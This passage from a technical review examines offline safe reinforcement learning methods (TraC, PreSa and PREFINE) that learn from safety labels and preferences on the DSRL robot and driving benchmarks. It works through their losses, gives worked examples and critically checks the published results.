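$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TraC}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[m_d\, g(\tau)\, y_\tau \log \sigma\big(S_\theta(\tau)\big) + m_u\, g(\tau)\,(1-y_\tau) \log\big(1-\sigma(S_\theta(\tau))\big)\right],$$

where $y_\tau$ is 1 for desirable trajectories and 0 for undesirable ones, and $m_d$ and $m_u$ balance the two sets. The policy ratios from the earlier example show the difference from CPL. A desirable trajectory with a product of 1.8 has a classification probability of 0.64 and a loss of 0.44, and an undesirable one with a product of 0.8 has a loss of 0.59. Once the product for an undesirable trajectory has fallen to 0.01, its loss is 0.01, so there is almost nothing left to gain from reducing it further.

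TraC compares each trajectory's score with a fixed value of zero, which is the score every trajectory gets when the policy is identical to the reference. It trains the policy to score desirable trajectories above zero and undesirable ones below it. CPL can fit a preference by making both segments less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further, whereas in TraC making a desirable trajectory less likely always increases its loss.

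Undesirable trajectories still don't show which actions would be better. Gong and colleagues use policies with a fixed spread around a predicted action, so the log policy ratio reduces to a difference of squared distances from the recorded action. Suppose an undesirable trajectory contains a steering action of 0.2 where the reference policy would choose 0.3. Changing the prediction to 0.7 or to −0.3 lowers the score by the same amount, since both are 0.5 away from the recorded action. One of these changes might take the car off the road, and the policy can learn which one only from the desirable trajectories.

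The score also matches the sorting of trajectories imperfectly. In SafetyGymnasium, Gong and colleagues used a discount of 0.99, which gives an action 500 steps into a trajectory less than 1 per cent of the weight of the first action. A collision at that point can make the whole trajectory undesirable, but the loss then mostly discourages the actions at the beginning. In MetaDrive they used no discount but trained on segments a quarter of the length of a trajectory. If each segment takes the label of its trajectory, harmless driving before or after a crash counts as behaviour to avoid.

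### TraC on the 38 DSRL tasks

The natural comparison is with behaviour cloning on only the safe trajectories, which uses the same cost records without these extra steps. The averages below are from Gong and colleagues, and the safe tasks are counted from their results for each task.

| Suite | Safe-only cloning: reward | Cost | Safe tasks | TraC: reward | Cost | Safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
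| SafetyGymnasium | 0.34 | 0.75 | 17 of 21 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 17 of 21 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 0.52 | 0.82 | 6 of 8 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 8 of 8 |
| MetaDrive | 0.18 | 0.58 | 8 of 9 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 9 of 9 |

In MetaDrive, TraC earned almost three times the reward at about the same cost, which is strong evidence that the extra steps can help. In SafetyGymnasium, its advantage is small. TraC exceeded the cost limit on two circle-driving tasks, with normalised costs of 1.85 and 2.33, and on two tasks with a speed limit, with 3.21 and 2.50. Safe-only cloning had costs of 1.07 and 0.54 on the same speed tasks. Gong and colleagues write that TraC learned the largest number of safe policies in all three suites, but by their figures it ties with safe-only cloning in SafetyGymnasium.

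Other methods earned more reward but had higher costs. Constrained Decision Transformer, a sequence model that accounts for safety constraints, had rewards of 0.54 in SafetyGymnasium and 0.68 in BulletSafetyGym, but its average costs were slightly above the limit and only 21 of its 38 policies were safe. COptiDICE's average costs were 2.55 to 2.77, well above Kim and colleagues' figures for the same method, so small differences between papers' results on this benchmark mean little.

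Gong and colleagues also trained TraC on three tasks using only the desirable or only the undesirable trajectories. Using only undesirable ones typically gave very low rewards and sometimes very high costs, as one would expect if bad examples don't show the policy what to do. Using only desirable ones gave high rewards and fairly low costs, and using both sets worked best. Much of TraC's performance therefore comes from imitating the best safe trajectories, and the undesirable ones improve it further.

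The shares $x$ and $y$ affected the results on individual tasks, and Gong and colleagues chose different values for each suite. In BulletSafetyGym and MetaDrive they set $y$ to zero, so every undesirable trajectory was unsafe. The minimum weight $\delta$ made little difference. The ratio $\eta$ of the two sets' total balancing weights mattered more. Raising it from 0.25 to 2 lowered the reward from 0.74 to 0.66 on a MetaDrive task and from 0.21 to 0.14 on a pushing task. Gong and colleagues explain the drop by saying that a higher $\eta$ gives desirable trajectories less weight, but under their formula, $\eta = m_d N_d / (m_u N_u)$ with $N_d$ and $N_u$ trajectories in the two sets, it gives them more. The cause of the drop is therefore unclear.

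The cloned reference policy was essential. Without the cloning stage, the average reward in BulletSafetyGym fell from 0.61 to 0.12 and the cost rose from 0.52 to 2.71. When Gong and colleagues kept that stage but replaced the reference policy in the score with a uniform one, the reward stayed at 0.61 and the cost rose to 0.99. Almost all of that increase came from one task, moving a four-legged robot in a circle, where the cost rose from 0.98 to 4.73. The average cost on the other seven tasks was 0.45 with either reference policy. TraC seems to stay near the recorded behaviour mainly because training starts there, and less because of the reference policy in its loss.

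## PreSa: preferences and safety labels in one objective

TraC needs the total reward and cost of every trajectory. PreSa (Preference and Safety Alignment), which the same three researchers presented at the AAMAS conference in 2026, uses safety labels and preferences about task performance. Gong and colleagues train the policy on the preferences with CPL's loss, under the constraint that the policy's own action probabilities must separate the safe segments from the unsafe ones. Labellers don't have to judge which of two segments is more dangerous, as they do in Safe RLHF.

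### Scoring a segment against the average

PreSa takes CPL's score $S_\theta(\varsigma)$ for a segment $\varsigma$, with temperature $\beta$, and subtracts the average score:

$$u_\theta(\varsigma) = S_\theta(\varsigma) - \bar S_\theta.$$

The reference point $\bar S_\theta$ is the average over all recorded segments. It changes with the policy, but each gradient step treats it as a constant. The difference $u_\theta$ is the segment's utility, which is positive if training has raised the segment's score by more than the average.

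Let $y$ be $+1$ for a safe segment and $-1$ for an unsafe one. PreSa interprets

$$p_\theta(\varsigma) = \sigma\big(y\,u_\theta(\varsigma)\big)$$

as the probability of classifying the segment correctly, and its safety loss is $\mathbb{E}[w_y(1-p_\theta(\varsigma))]$, where the weights $w_y$ balance the safe and unsafe segments.

This loss comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. People compare an outcome with a reference point, respond less and less to further gains or losses, and mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a loss for language models on these ideas in *KTO*. It needs only each answer to be labelled desirable or undesirable, and it performed as well as or better than DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. They replaced Kahneman and Tversky's formula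 with a sigmoid because the original was numerically unstable, and PreSa keeps the sigmoid. The psychology is now mostly motivation, and the loss in effect trains the policy as a classifier, much as TraC does.

The sigmoid does make a difference when the policy is badly wrong. Suppose an unsafe segment has a utility of 6, so that $p$ is 0.0025. TraC's loss uses the logarithm of the probability, so its gradient would be $1-p$, or almost 1. PreSa's gradient is $p(1-p)$, or about 0.0025, so the segment barely affects training. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove the general version of this and see it as both good and bad, because an example that resists training may have the wrong label but may also be difficult and important. PreSa's loss gives the same tiny gradient to a labelling mistake and to a dangerous manoeuvre that the policy has learned thoroughly. Training starts with every utility at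 zero, where the gradient is largest, so a segment should reach this state only if the preferences push it there.

PreSa also differs from TraC in using a moving reference point, whereas TraC compares every score with zero. In KTO the estimated reference point is never below zero, so a desirable answer counts as a gain only if it becomes more likely than before. PreSa's reference point can be negative. If half of the segments are safe with scores of −1 and the other half are unsafe with scores of −7, the reference point is −4, the utilities are 3 and −3, and $p$ is 0.95 for every segment. Yet with $\beta = 1$ and no discount, the policy is only 37 per cent as likely as the reference policy to reproduce each safe segment.

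### The constraint and its multiplier

Gong and colleagues first describe the acceptable policies as those for which $p_\theta(\varsigma)$ is at least a threshold $\delta$ on every segment. The problem they actually solve constrains the average:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPL}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[p_\theta(\varsigma)\right] \ge \delta.$$

The preference loss uses the same sum of log policy ratios with its own temperature, $\alpha$. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ joins the two parts:

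$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPL}}(\theta) + \lambda\big(\delta - \mathbb{E}\left[p_\theta(\varsigma)\right]\big).$$

In training, the weight $w_y$ multiplies each segment's term $\delta - p_\theta(\varsigma)$.

The preferred segment in the CPL example had policy ratios of 1.5 and 1.2, which gave it a score of 0.588. Suppose it is safe and the reference point is 0.1. Its utility is 0.488, so

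$$p = \sigma(0.488) = 0.62.$$

The policy classifies the segment as safe, but with confidence well below the 0.95 threshold that Gong and colleagues used in BulletSafetyGym. If the average over the data were also 0.62, the constraint would fall short by 0.33. Ignoring the weights, a step size of 0.005 would raise the multiplier by 0.0017, and the next policy update would give slightly more weight to classification and less to preferences. The multiplier keeps rising until the average reaches 0.95. At the start of this stage, the policy is identical to the reference policy, so every $p$ is 0.5 and the shortfall is 0.45.

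To reach 0.95, a safe segment needs a utility of $\ln 19 = 2.94$, and its score alone is seldom that high. As in TraC, a log policy ratio is a difference of squared distances from the recorded action, so a segment's score cannot exceed $\beta$ times the reference policy's total squared error on that segment. If the cloned reference policy misses each of 64 recorded actions by 0.1, the highest possible score is 0.64 with $\beta = 1$. Even with that score, the segment would reach 0.95 only if the reference point fell to −2.3. Training therefore has to meet the threshold mainly by moving the policy away from the actions in unsafe segments, which, as with TraC, does not specify which actions would be better.

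Preferences and safety labels can conflict. If a viewer prefers an unsafe overtaking manoeuvre to a safe wait, the preference loss favours overtaking and the constraint favours waiting, so the result depends on the multiplier. The two need not conflict when both segments of a pair are unsafe, because scores of −4 and −6, for example, can satisfy both parts of the objective. Gong and colleagues tested the effect of removing every pair whose preferred segment was unsafe. In BulletSafetyGym, average reward fell from 0.41 to 0.05 and normalised cost rose from 0.81 to 1.77. They conclude that preferences matter even among unsafe segments. Having less data probably doesn't fully explain the worse results, because a separate test with only 500 of the 10,000 pairs gave a reward of 0.43 and a cost of 1.09.

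PreSa needs no reinforcement learning, since it trains both the policy and the multiplier on fixed data. It must still solve a min-max problem, which Gong and colleagues list among its limitations. If no policy can satisfy the constraint, the multiplier keeps growing. A constant shortfall of 0.1 would add 5 to the multiplier over 10,000 steps, and eventually the preferences would have little influence on the policy.

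### What the constraint and the bound cover

Requiring an average of 0.95 is much weaker than requiring 0.95 on every segment. A dataset of 10,000 pairs contains 20,000 segments, so the constraint would hold if the policy classified 19,000 of them correctly with certainty and got the other 1,000 completely wrong. In driving data, those 1,000 could all show the same dangerous manoeuvre.

The weights change the average further. In BulletSafetyGym, unsafe segments have ten times the total weight of safe ones. If the policy classifies unsafe segments correctly with a probability of 0.99, the weighted average reaches 0.95 once that probability is 0.55 for safe segments, only slightly above chance. This emphasis is sensible for a safety method, but it does little to keep the policy close to the safe behaviour in the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a ratio of desirable to undesirable total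 weight between 1 and 1.5, and a lower one when avoiding harm matters most. Gong and colleagues used a lower ratio, 0.1, in BulletSafetyGym, but a ratio of 2 in SafetyGymnasium.

They also prove a generalisation bound. Let $\hat F$ be the average of $p_\theta$ over $N$ labelled segments and $F$ its expected value on new segments from the same source. With probability at least $1-\tau$, every policy in the class satisfies

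$$\left|F - \hat F\right| \le 2\,\mathfrak{R}_N + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\tau)}{2N}}.$$

The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how well policies of this kind could fit random labels. For 20,000 segments and 95 per cent confidence, the last term is 0.01. Gong and colleagues do not calculate the first term, which can be large for a neural network. The bound also assumes that the segments are independent, but many of the 20,000 segments come from the same trajectories, because BulletSafetyGym has about 1,800 trajectories per task.

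This bound does not support Gong and colleagues' conclusion that a policy that is safe on the data will, with high confidence, remain safe when deployed. The new segments it covers come from the same source as the training data, so they show what the recorded drivers did. A deployed policy creates its own segments, and the bound does not cover this distribution shift. The bound also concerns classification and has no term for cost. A policy can be very unlikely to repeat any recorded accident and still cause new ones.

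Haroon and Fleming (2026) write in *Certified Safety Curation* that none of the recent work on preferences in offline safe reinforcement learning, including PreSa, has a statistical guarantee. Their own method learns a safety score from comparisons of segments, selects the trajectories with the best scores and clones them. It tests the selection using people's judgements of whether each of 200 randomly chosen trajectories exceeded its cost limit. It has at most a 10 per cent chance of certifying a selection in which more than a quarter of the trajectories are unsafe. It certified a selection on four of 15 DSRL tasks. Haroon and Fleming state explicitly that this guarantee, too, covers only the data.

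### Results on the 38 tasks

Gong and colleagues tested PreSa on DSRL with artificial judgements computed from the benchmark's records. Their main two-stage baseline is an offline version of Safe RLHF, which fits a reward model and a cost model to the judgements, then trains a Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) on the predicted rewards and costs. They also compared PreSa with behaviour cloning on only the segments labelled safe.

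The first two methods in the table use recorded rewards or costs, and the other three use judgements. The count of safe tasks comes from the results for each task.

| Method | SafetyGymnasium: reward | Cost | BulletSafetyGym: reward | Cost | MetaDrive: reward | Cost | Safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning safe trajectories | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 31 of 38 |
| CDT | 0.54 | 1.06 | 0.68 | 1.04 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 21 of 38 |
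| Cloning safe segments | 0.38 | 1.34 | 0.53 | 2.11 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 21 of 38 |
| Safe RLHF with CDT | 0.32 | 1.70 | 0.59 | 1.49 | 0.37 | 1.25 | 12 of 38 |
| PreSa | 0.25 | 1.23 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 31 of 38 |

PreSa learned safe policies on many more tasks than the other methods trained on judgements, and on as many as cloning whole safe trajectories did. This is a good result for a method that is never given a cost. TraC, which uses the recorded totals, was safe on 34 tasks and earned more reward in every suite, so doing without those totals still lowers performance.

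The comparison with Safe RLHF supports the argument that errors in learned models affect the policy. When CDT received predicted rewards and costs instead of the true ones, its average cost rose by 0.45 to 0.64 and its reward fell in every suite. However, CDT slightly exceeded the limit in two suites even with the true rewards and costs. The two-stage approach might have done better with a different algorithm for the second stage.

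The averages do not support Gong and colleagues' claim in the short conference version that PreSa consistently satisfies the safety constraints while earning higher rewards than competing methods that learn from judgements. PreSa earned lower rewards than the Safe RLHF variant in all three suites, and its average cost in SafetyGymnasium was above the limit. The claim is more defensible if unsafe policies are excluded from the comparison.

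PreSa was unsafe on seven tasks. Its cost was 1.87 on the easier version of a button-pressing task with a simulated car, 1.27 on the harder version, and 1.96 for a swimming robot under a speed limit. The four highest costs were 5.89 for a hopping robot and 4.11 for a running one, both under speed limits, and 3.78 for a four-legged robot and 2.86 for a car, both moving in a circle. The table of representative tasks in the body of the paper includes the first three of these tasks but omits the four with the highest costs. It reports an average cost of 0.78 for SafetyGymnasium, although the ten tasks it lists average 0.89 and all 21 average 1.23.

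On the hopping and running tasks, cloning the safe segments worked much better than PreSa. It used the same safety labels but earned more reward, with costs of 0.64 and 0.54. This is probably because reward comes from moving fast and cost from moving too fast, so the preferences often favour the unsafe segment. That can't be the full explanation, though, because PreSa didn't have this problem on two other robots with speed limits.

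In many other tasks, PreSa achieved a low cost by giving up reward. In a task where a ball has to move in a circle, PreSa had a cost of 0.03 and a reward of 0.22, while a policy cloned from safe trajectories had a cost of 0.65 and a reward of 0.52. Both policies were safe, since the permitted cost was 1. In MetaDrive, by contrast, PreSa earned almost twice the reward of the cloned policy at a slightly lower cost.

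Haroon and Fleming's results suggest that judging segments causes some of the difficulty. In their tests, cloning only safe segments gave safe policies on two of 15 tasks, compared with 12 for cloning whole safe trajectories. They argue that avoiding a hazard takes many coordinated steps, and that selecting individual segments breaks up this sequence. A segment that ends just before a collision can also be labelled safe, in which case PreSa's constraint treats the approach to the collision as behaviour to keep.

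### The cost limit and the choice of settings

The cost limit affects PreSa only through the safety labels, and changing the limit may change few of them. For a drone that flies in a circle, raising the limit from 10 to 40 increased the number of safe segments from 4,625 to 5,739 out of 20,000. The trained policies hardly changed, with actual costs of about 13, 11 and 12 under limits of 10, 20 and 40. The normalised costs were 1.34, 0.55 and 0.29. Their average of 0.72 counts as safe, although the actual cost exceeded the strictest limit and was less than a third of the loosest.

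The threshold $\delta$ also affects how cautious the policy is. Raising it from 0.55 to 0.95 in BulletSafetyGym lowered the average cost from 2.54 to 0.81 and the reward from 0.51 to 0.41. But the threshold is a probability of correct classification and has no fixed relation to the cost limit. The task in which a ball runs between boundaries was already safe at 0.65, with a cost of 0.43, while the equivalent drone task still had a cost of 2.63 at 0.85. There is no obvious way to choose $\delta$ without running the policy.

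PreSa seems less robust to the choice of the temperatures $\alpha$ and $\beta$ than Gong and colleagues say, judging by their full results for BulletSafetyGym. In the table, $\eta$ is the total weight of the safe segments divided by that of the unsafe ones.

| Change from the main settings | Average reward | Average cost | Ball running: cost | Drone running: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ($\alpha = 0.2$, $\beta = 1$, $\delta = 0.95$, $\eta = 0.1$) | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
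| $\alpha = 0.4$ | 0.43 | 1.26 | 0.10 | 2.49 |
| $\alpha = 0.6$ | 0.48 | 2.12 | 2.80 | 2.67 |
| $\alpha = 0.8$ | 0.44 | 1.35 | 0.12 | 2.47 |
| $\beta = 0.25$ | 0.43 | 1.19 | 0.11 | 2.61 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.43 | 1.23 | 0.09 | 2.49 |
| $\beta = 0.75$ | 0.44 | 1.88 | 2.67 | 2.13 |
| $\delta = 0.85$ | 0.46 | 1.68 | 0.17 | 2.63 |
| $\eta = 0.5$ | 0.46 | 1.65 | 4.40 | 3.41 |
| No reference point | 0.53 | 1.93 | 1.59 | 2.77 |

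The ball's cost jumps from 0.10 to 2.80 and back to 0.12 as $\alpha$ goes from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.8. A temperature shouldn't have such an effect in the middle of its range, so training may be unstable. Of the settings in the table, only the main one has an average cost below 1, and it is the only one where the running drone is safe. We would expect this pattern if the researchers had chosen the settings by running the trained policies in the simulator. A user with only recordings could not do this, so the published costs may be lower than such a user would get.

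Removing the weights $w_y$ had an even larger effect. On four tasks, the average cost rose from 0.29 to 3.72, and the reward fell from 0.28 to 0.02. The labels in these tasks can be very unbalanced. For example, only about a fifth of the running ball's segments are safe under the strictest limit.

PreSa can work with less data. Its average cost in BulletSafetyGym was 2.01 with 100 pairs and 0.84 with 2,000, which is almost as good as with the full 10,000. But 2,000 pairs still require 2,000 comparisons and 4,000 safety labels for one simulated task.

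### Separate judgements from people

In the highway simulator's intersection and U-turn scenarios, labellers compared pairs of segments by how well the car completed its task and marked each segment as safe or unsafe. They also gave a general preference based on both. They made each kind of judgement in its own session, with the recordings in a new random order, to reduce the influence of earlier answers on later ones.

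CPL was trained on the general preferences, while PreSa and the Safe RLHF variant were trained on the separate judgements. People then watched the resulting drives without knowing which method produced each one. Task-completion scores are relative to PreSa's.

| Method | Intersection: safe drives | U-turn: safe drives | Average: safe drives | Average: task completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL, general preferences | 80% | 73% | 77% | 0.91 |
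| Safe RLHF with CDT | 70% | 55% | 63% | 0.87 |
| PreSa | 87% | 83% | 85% | 1.00 |

Gong and colleagues describe the sample as 10 trajectories per approach across three seeds. If this means 30 drives per task for each method, each method's average over the two tasks is based on 60 drives. The difference of about 8 percentage points between PreSa and CPL would then have a standard error of about 7, so chance could easily explain it. The difference of 22 points between PreSa and Safe RLHF would be almost three times its standard error. Both standard errors may be too small because the calculation treats the drives as independent, although they come from only three training runs.

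The comparison with CPL is meant to show the value of separating safety from task performance. Separating them should help because a general preference records only which drive is better overall, not whether either was safe. But PreSa also received more information, with two safety labels per pair in addition to the single preference that CPL received. A fairer test would give CPL three times as many comparisons. The evaluators still judged about one in seven of PreSa's drives unsafe.

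Human judgements contain mistakes, which Gong and colleagues imitated by flipping some of the artificial ones on four BulletSafetyGym tasks. PreSa tolerated wrong preferences fairly well. Its policies stayed safe on all four tasks with 30 per cent of the preferences reversed, though the reward for the circling drone fell from 0.54 to 0.18. Wrong safety labels did more harm:

| Task | No wrong labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
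|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball running | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 1.49 |
| Ball circling | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Drone running | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Drone circling | 0.72 | 0.92 | 1.20 | 1.41 |

In the paper's own results, Binary Alignment did better than PreSa on some tasks with noisy safety labels, although the paper states that PreSa consistently outperformed the other methods at every noise level. Binary Alignment labels a segment as good only if it is both safe and preferred, then trains with the safety loss alone. With 10 per cent of the safety labels wrong, it had a lower cost and a higher reward than PreSa on the running drone task. With 20 per cent wrong, its cost on the running ball task was 0.03, compared with 0.92 for PreSa, at similar rewards.

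Binary Alignment's cost for the running ball fell from 4.79 with correct labels to 0.04 when a tenth of the labels were wrong. The cause may be unbalanced data, since few segments are both safe and preferred and random flips add more positive examples. Because worse data produced such a large improvement, it is hard to treat small differences between the methods as evidence of how they handle noise.

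## PREFINE: making an existing policy safer from comparisons

PreSa learns from thousands of labelled segments. Someone who already has a capable but unsafe policy may prefer to correct it with far fewer examples. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) proposes a direct method for doing this. The method starts from a high-reward policy, 100 safe trajectories and 20 unsafe ones, and aims to bring the average cost under the limit without losing reward.

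The paper's motivating example is two drives to the same destination, one of which involved speeding. People can say which drive was safer more easily than they can give each a score such as 7.3 out of 10. PREFINE needs trajectories sorted into safe and unsafe rather than comparisons between drives, and it builds its own comparisons by getting alternative actions from the policy.

### The training loop

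In the experiments, the reference policy is trained by behaviour cloning on the high-reward trajectories in a DSRL dataset, regardless of their cost. It stays fixed while a copy of it is trained further.

Each training step takes some safe and some unsafe trajectories and goes through their recorded states. In every state, the current policy samples an alternative to the recorded action. If the trajectory is safe, the recorded action is $a^+$, the better one, and the alternative is $a^-$, the worse one. If the trajectory is unsafe, the roles are reversed. PREFINE then compares the two log policy ratios, as DPO does:

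$$\Delta(s,a^+,a^-) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+ \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^+ \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^- \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^- \mid s)}.$$

The loss has one part for each set of trajectories:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{safe}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(s,a^+) \sim D_{\mathrm{safe}},\ a^- \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) + \lambda\log\pi_\theta(a^+ \mid s)\right],$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{unsafe}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(s,a^-) \sim D_{\mathrm{unsafe}},\ a^+ \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)\right].$$

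Training minimises their sum. The term with $\lambda$ is ordinary behaviour cloning on the safe trajectories. The weight $\lambda$ is fixed, unlike the multipliers in Safe RLHF and PreSa, so there is no min-max problem to solve. The main settings were $\beta = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 1.6$ in SafetyGymnasium, and $\beta = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 1$ in BulletSafetyGym.

Suppose a safe trip includes a wait behind a slow vehicle. The reference policy waits with probability 0.2 and overtakes with probability 0.8. After some training, the current policy waits with probability 0.3, and it now samples overtaking as the alternative. The policy ratios are $0.3/0.2 = 1.5$ for waiting and $0.7/0.8 = 0.875$ for overtaking, so

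$$\Delta = \log 1.5 - \log 0.875 = 0.54.$$

With the BulletSafetyGym settings, the comparison loss is $-\log\sigma(0.2 \times 0.54) = 0.64$ and the imitation loss is $-\log 0.3 = 1.20$. Both fall if waiting becomes more likely. If the policy's only parameter is the log odds of waiting, the comparison loss pushes it up with a gradient of 0.095 and the imitation loss with a gradient of 0.7. One step of size 0.1 on both losses raises the probability of waiting from 0.300 to 0.317, while the same step on the comparison loss alone would raise it to 0.302.

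### Why the alternatives have to be invented

DPO needs two answers to the same prompt, and the equivalent in a control task is two actions in the same state. The value of that state is the same for both actions and cancels, which avoids the difficulty with starting points that led CPL to its regret assumption. But in a continuous state space, two recorded trajectories almost never pass through exactly the same state, so hardly any such pairs exist in the data.

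Verma and colleagues considered finding the most similar state in the other set and using the action recorded there. With only 20 unsafe trajectories, the most similar state may still be quite different, and braking that is dangerous at one speed can be harmless at another. Sampling from the current policy always gives an action that the policy might take in the exact state.

CPL and TraC score whole segments or trajectories, so they don't need invented actions. PREFINE compares single actions, but its labels describe whole trajectories. On HalfCheetah, a task in which a two-legged robot runs under a speed limit, the 20 unsafe trajectories had an average cost of about 222 over 1,000 steps. If each step above the speed limit adds 1 to the cost, the robot was within the limit on about 78 per cent of the steps. PREFINE still treats every recorded action in those trajectories as worse than the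 action the policy samples.

The sampled actions are separate alternatives in the recorded states, although the paper calls them a counterfactual trajectory. If the car had overtaken, it would next have been in the oncoming lane, but PREFINE samples the next alternative in the recorded state, where the car is still behind the slow vehicle. The loss therefore contains no information about where an alternative would have led.

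### When the invented alternative is the safer one

PREFINE assumes that the sampled actions are, on average, less safe than the recorded actions in safe trajectories and safer than those in unsafe trajectories. The assumption about safe trajectories is plausible early in training, when the policy is still dangerous, but becomes less plausible as training succeeds, because a safer policy produces safer samples.

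The second half is doubtful from the start, because the supposedly better actions initially come from a policy that behaves worse overall than the recordings it should improve on. On HalfCheetah, the reference policy had a normalised cost of 8.01. Under DSRL's usual limits of 20, 40 and 80, that is about 275 per episode, compared with 222 for the unsafe trajectories. By the same calculation, the reference policy has a higher cost than the trajectories marked unsafe on all seven SafetyGymnasium tasks in the experiments.

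Verma and colleagues measured how often the labels of the recorded and sampled behaviour contradicted each other during the first 200,000 training steps. On HalfCheetah, the rate fell only from about 70 to 62 per cent. On Walker2d, another running task with a speed limit, it fell from about 54 to 38 per cent. Borrowing actions from similar recorded states where possible gave higher rates, which fell from about 90 to 75 per cent on HalfCheetah and about 75 to 60 per cent on Walker2d.

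These rates are hard to interpret. The paper defines a mismatch as a pair in which the recorded and sampled behaviour have different safety indicators, but a good comparison between a safe and an unsafe action needs that difference. Since the paper treats mismatches as contradictory labels, it presumably counts pairs labelled in the wrong order. If so, most of the comparisons on HalfCheetah were still wrong after 200,000 steps. The published rate also combines safe and unsafe trajectories, although a safer policy should produce more errors on the safe ones and fewer on the unsafe ones.

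Training can succeed despite these errors because the invented actions have little influence on the average update. At the first step, the trained policy equals the reference policy, so $\Delta$ is 0 for every pair and every comparison has the same weight. The average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ over actions sampled from the policy itself is zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1. If the gradient treats the sampled actions as fixed data, their effects cancel on average, and the update moves the policy towards the recorded safe actions and away from the recorded unsafe ones.

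Later in training the weights differ slightly. In safe trajectories, the loss pushes hardest against sampled actions that have become more likely than under the reference policy, and in unsafe ones it pushes hardest in favour of those that have become less likely. Both effects pull the policy back towards the reference. When the log policy ratios are small compared with $1/\beta$, this works like a KL penalty with weight $\beta^2/4$, or about 0.0006 at $\beta = 0.05$.

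PREFINE's update never uses the cost of the alternative action it samples, so the update is the same whether that action is safe or dangerous. A high mismatch rate is therefore less harmful than it sounds. But the alternatives can't add information about safety beyond the labels on the recorded trajectories, so they are unlikely to provide the sharper safety signal the paper attributes to them.

### The imitation term

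The imitation term protects against a loss of reward. When Verma and colleagues removed it, the policy's cost fell further than with the full loss, but within the first 10,000 steps its return fell below 88 per cent, presumably of the starting value. They conclude that the policy became too conservative.

A low $\beta$ helps explain this. At $\beta = 0.05$, $\Delta$ has to reach 40 before the weight of a comparison falls from 0.5 to 0.12, and by then the ratio between the two actions' probabilities has changed by a factor of $e^{40}$. Until then, the loss keeps lowering the probability of unsafe actions but does little to determine which actions replace them. The small $\beta$ doesn't slow this much, because the Adam optimiser rescales gradients and so takes steps of similar size even when the loss is small.

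The term raises the probability of the actions in the 100 safe trajectories, which may differ from what the reference policy would do. Verma and colleagues describe it as an anchor to the reference policy's high-reward behaviour, but it preserves reward only if those trajectories earned a high reward. On HalfCheetah they did, with an average return of 2,416 compared with 2,418 for the unsafe ones. On the task where a ball runs between boundaries, the safe trajectories averaged 276 and the unsafe ones 1,022. PREFINE's normalised reward there fell from 0.95 to 0.41, about what one would expect from imitating slower trajectories.

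The weight $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between reward and cost. In a test on Walker2d, raising $\lambda$ increased both reward and cost. The combination of a preference loss and an imitation term comes from regularised preference optimisation, a method for language models whose theory covers single answers. Verma and colleagues test the combination on long sequences of actions but do not extend the theory to them.

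### Results on 12 tasks

The experiments cover seven SafetyGymnasium tasks and five BulletSafetyGym tasks, with results averaged over three cost limits, five samples of trajectories and five random seeds. The baselines are behaviour cloning on the safe trajectories, PPL, SafeDICE and CPQ. CPQ is an offline reinforcement learning method that uses recorded rewards and costs. According to *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), it estimates future cost pessimistically and updates its reward estimates only where the cost is safe.

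Each cell in the table gives normalised reward, then normalised cost. The last two rows cover all 12 tasks and are derived from the published results for each task.

| Task | Reference policy | Behaviour cloning | PPL | SafeDICE | CPQ | PREFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 0.99 / 8.01 | 0.57 / 4.10 | 0.28 / 0.00 | 0.70 / 0.31 | 0.19 / 0.71 | 0.86 / 0.15 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 0.93 / 8.24 | 0.60 / 5.22 | 0.38 / 1.19 | 0.51 / 2.12 | 0.16 / 2.10 | 0.66 / 0.33 |
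| Point robot, reach goals | 0.64 / 2.82 | 0.22 / 0.82 | 0.46 / 0.95 | 0.24 / 0.26 | 0.25 / 0.20 | 0.40 / 0.24 |
| Ball running | 0.95 / 3.88 | 0.32 / 0.97 | 0.22 / 1.99 | 0.21 / 1.71 | 0.07 / 0.28 | 0.41 / 0.41 |
| Car circling | 0.97 / 4.58 | 0.77 / 1.17 | 0.59 / 1.73 | 0.62 / 0.91 | 0.19 / 0.33 | 0.54 / 1.23 |
| Drone running | 0.84 / 6.77 | 0.55 / 0.01 | 0.54 / 0.79 | 0.46 / 0.40 | 0.13 / 0.04 | 0.57 / 0.42 |
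| Average | 0.87 / 5.65 | 0.57 / 2.14 | 0.44 / 0.96 | 0.54 / 0.69 | 0.15 / 0.59 | 0.65 / 0.36 |
| Safe tasks | 0 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

PREFINE reduced the reference policy's average cost by 94 per cent and had the highest average reward of the trained methods. Its only violation was on the car-circling task, where SafeDICE was safe and earned more reward. CPQ was safe on ten tasks but earned very little reward.

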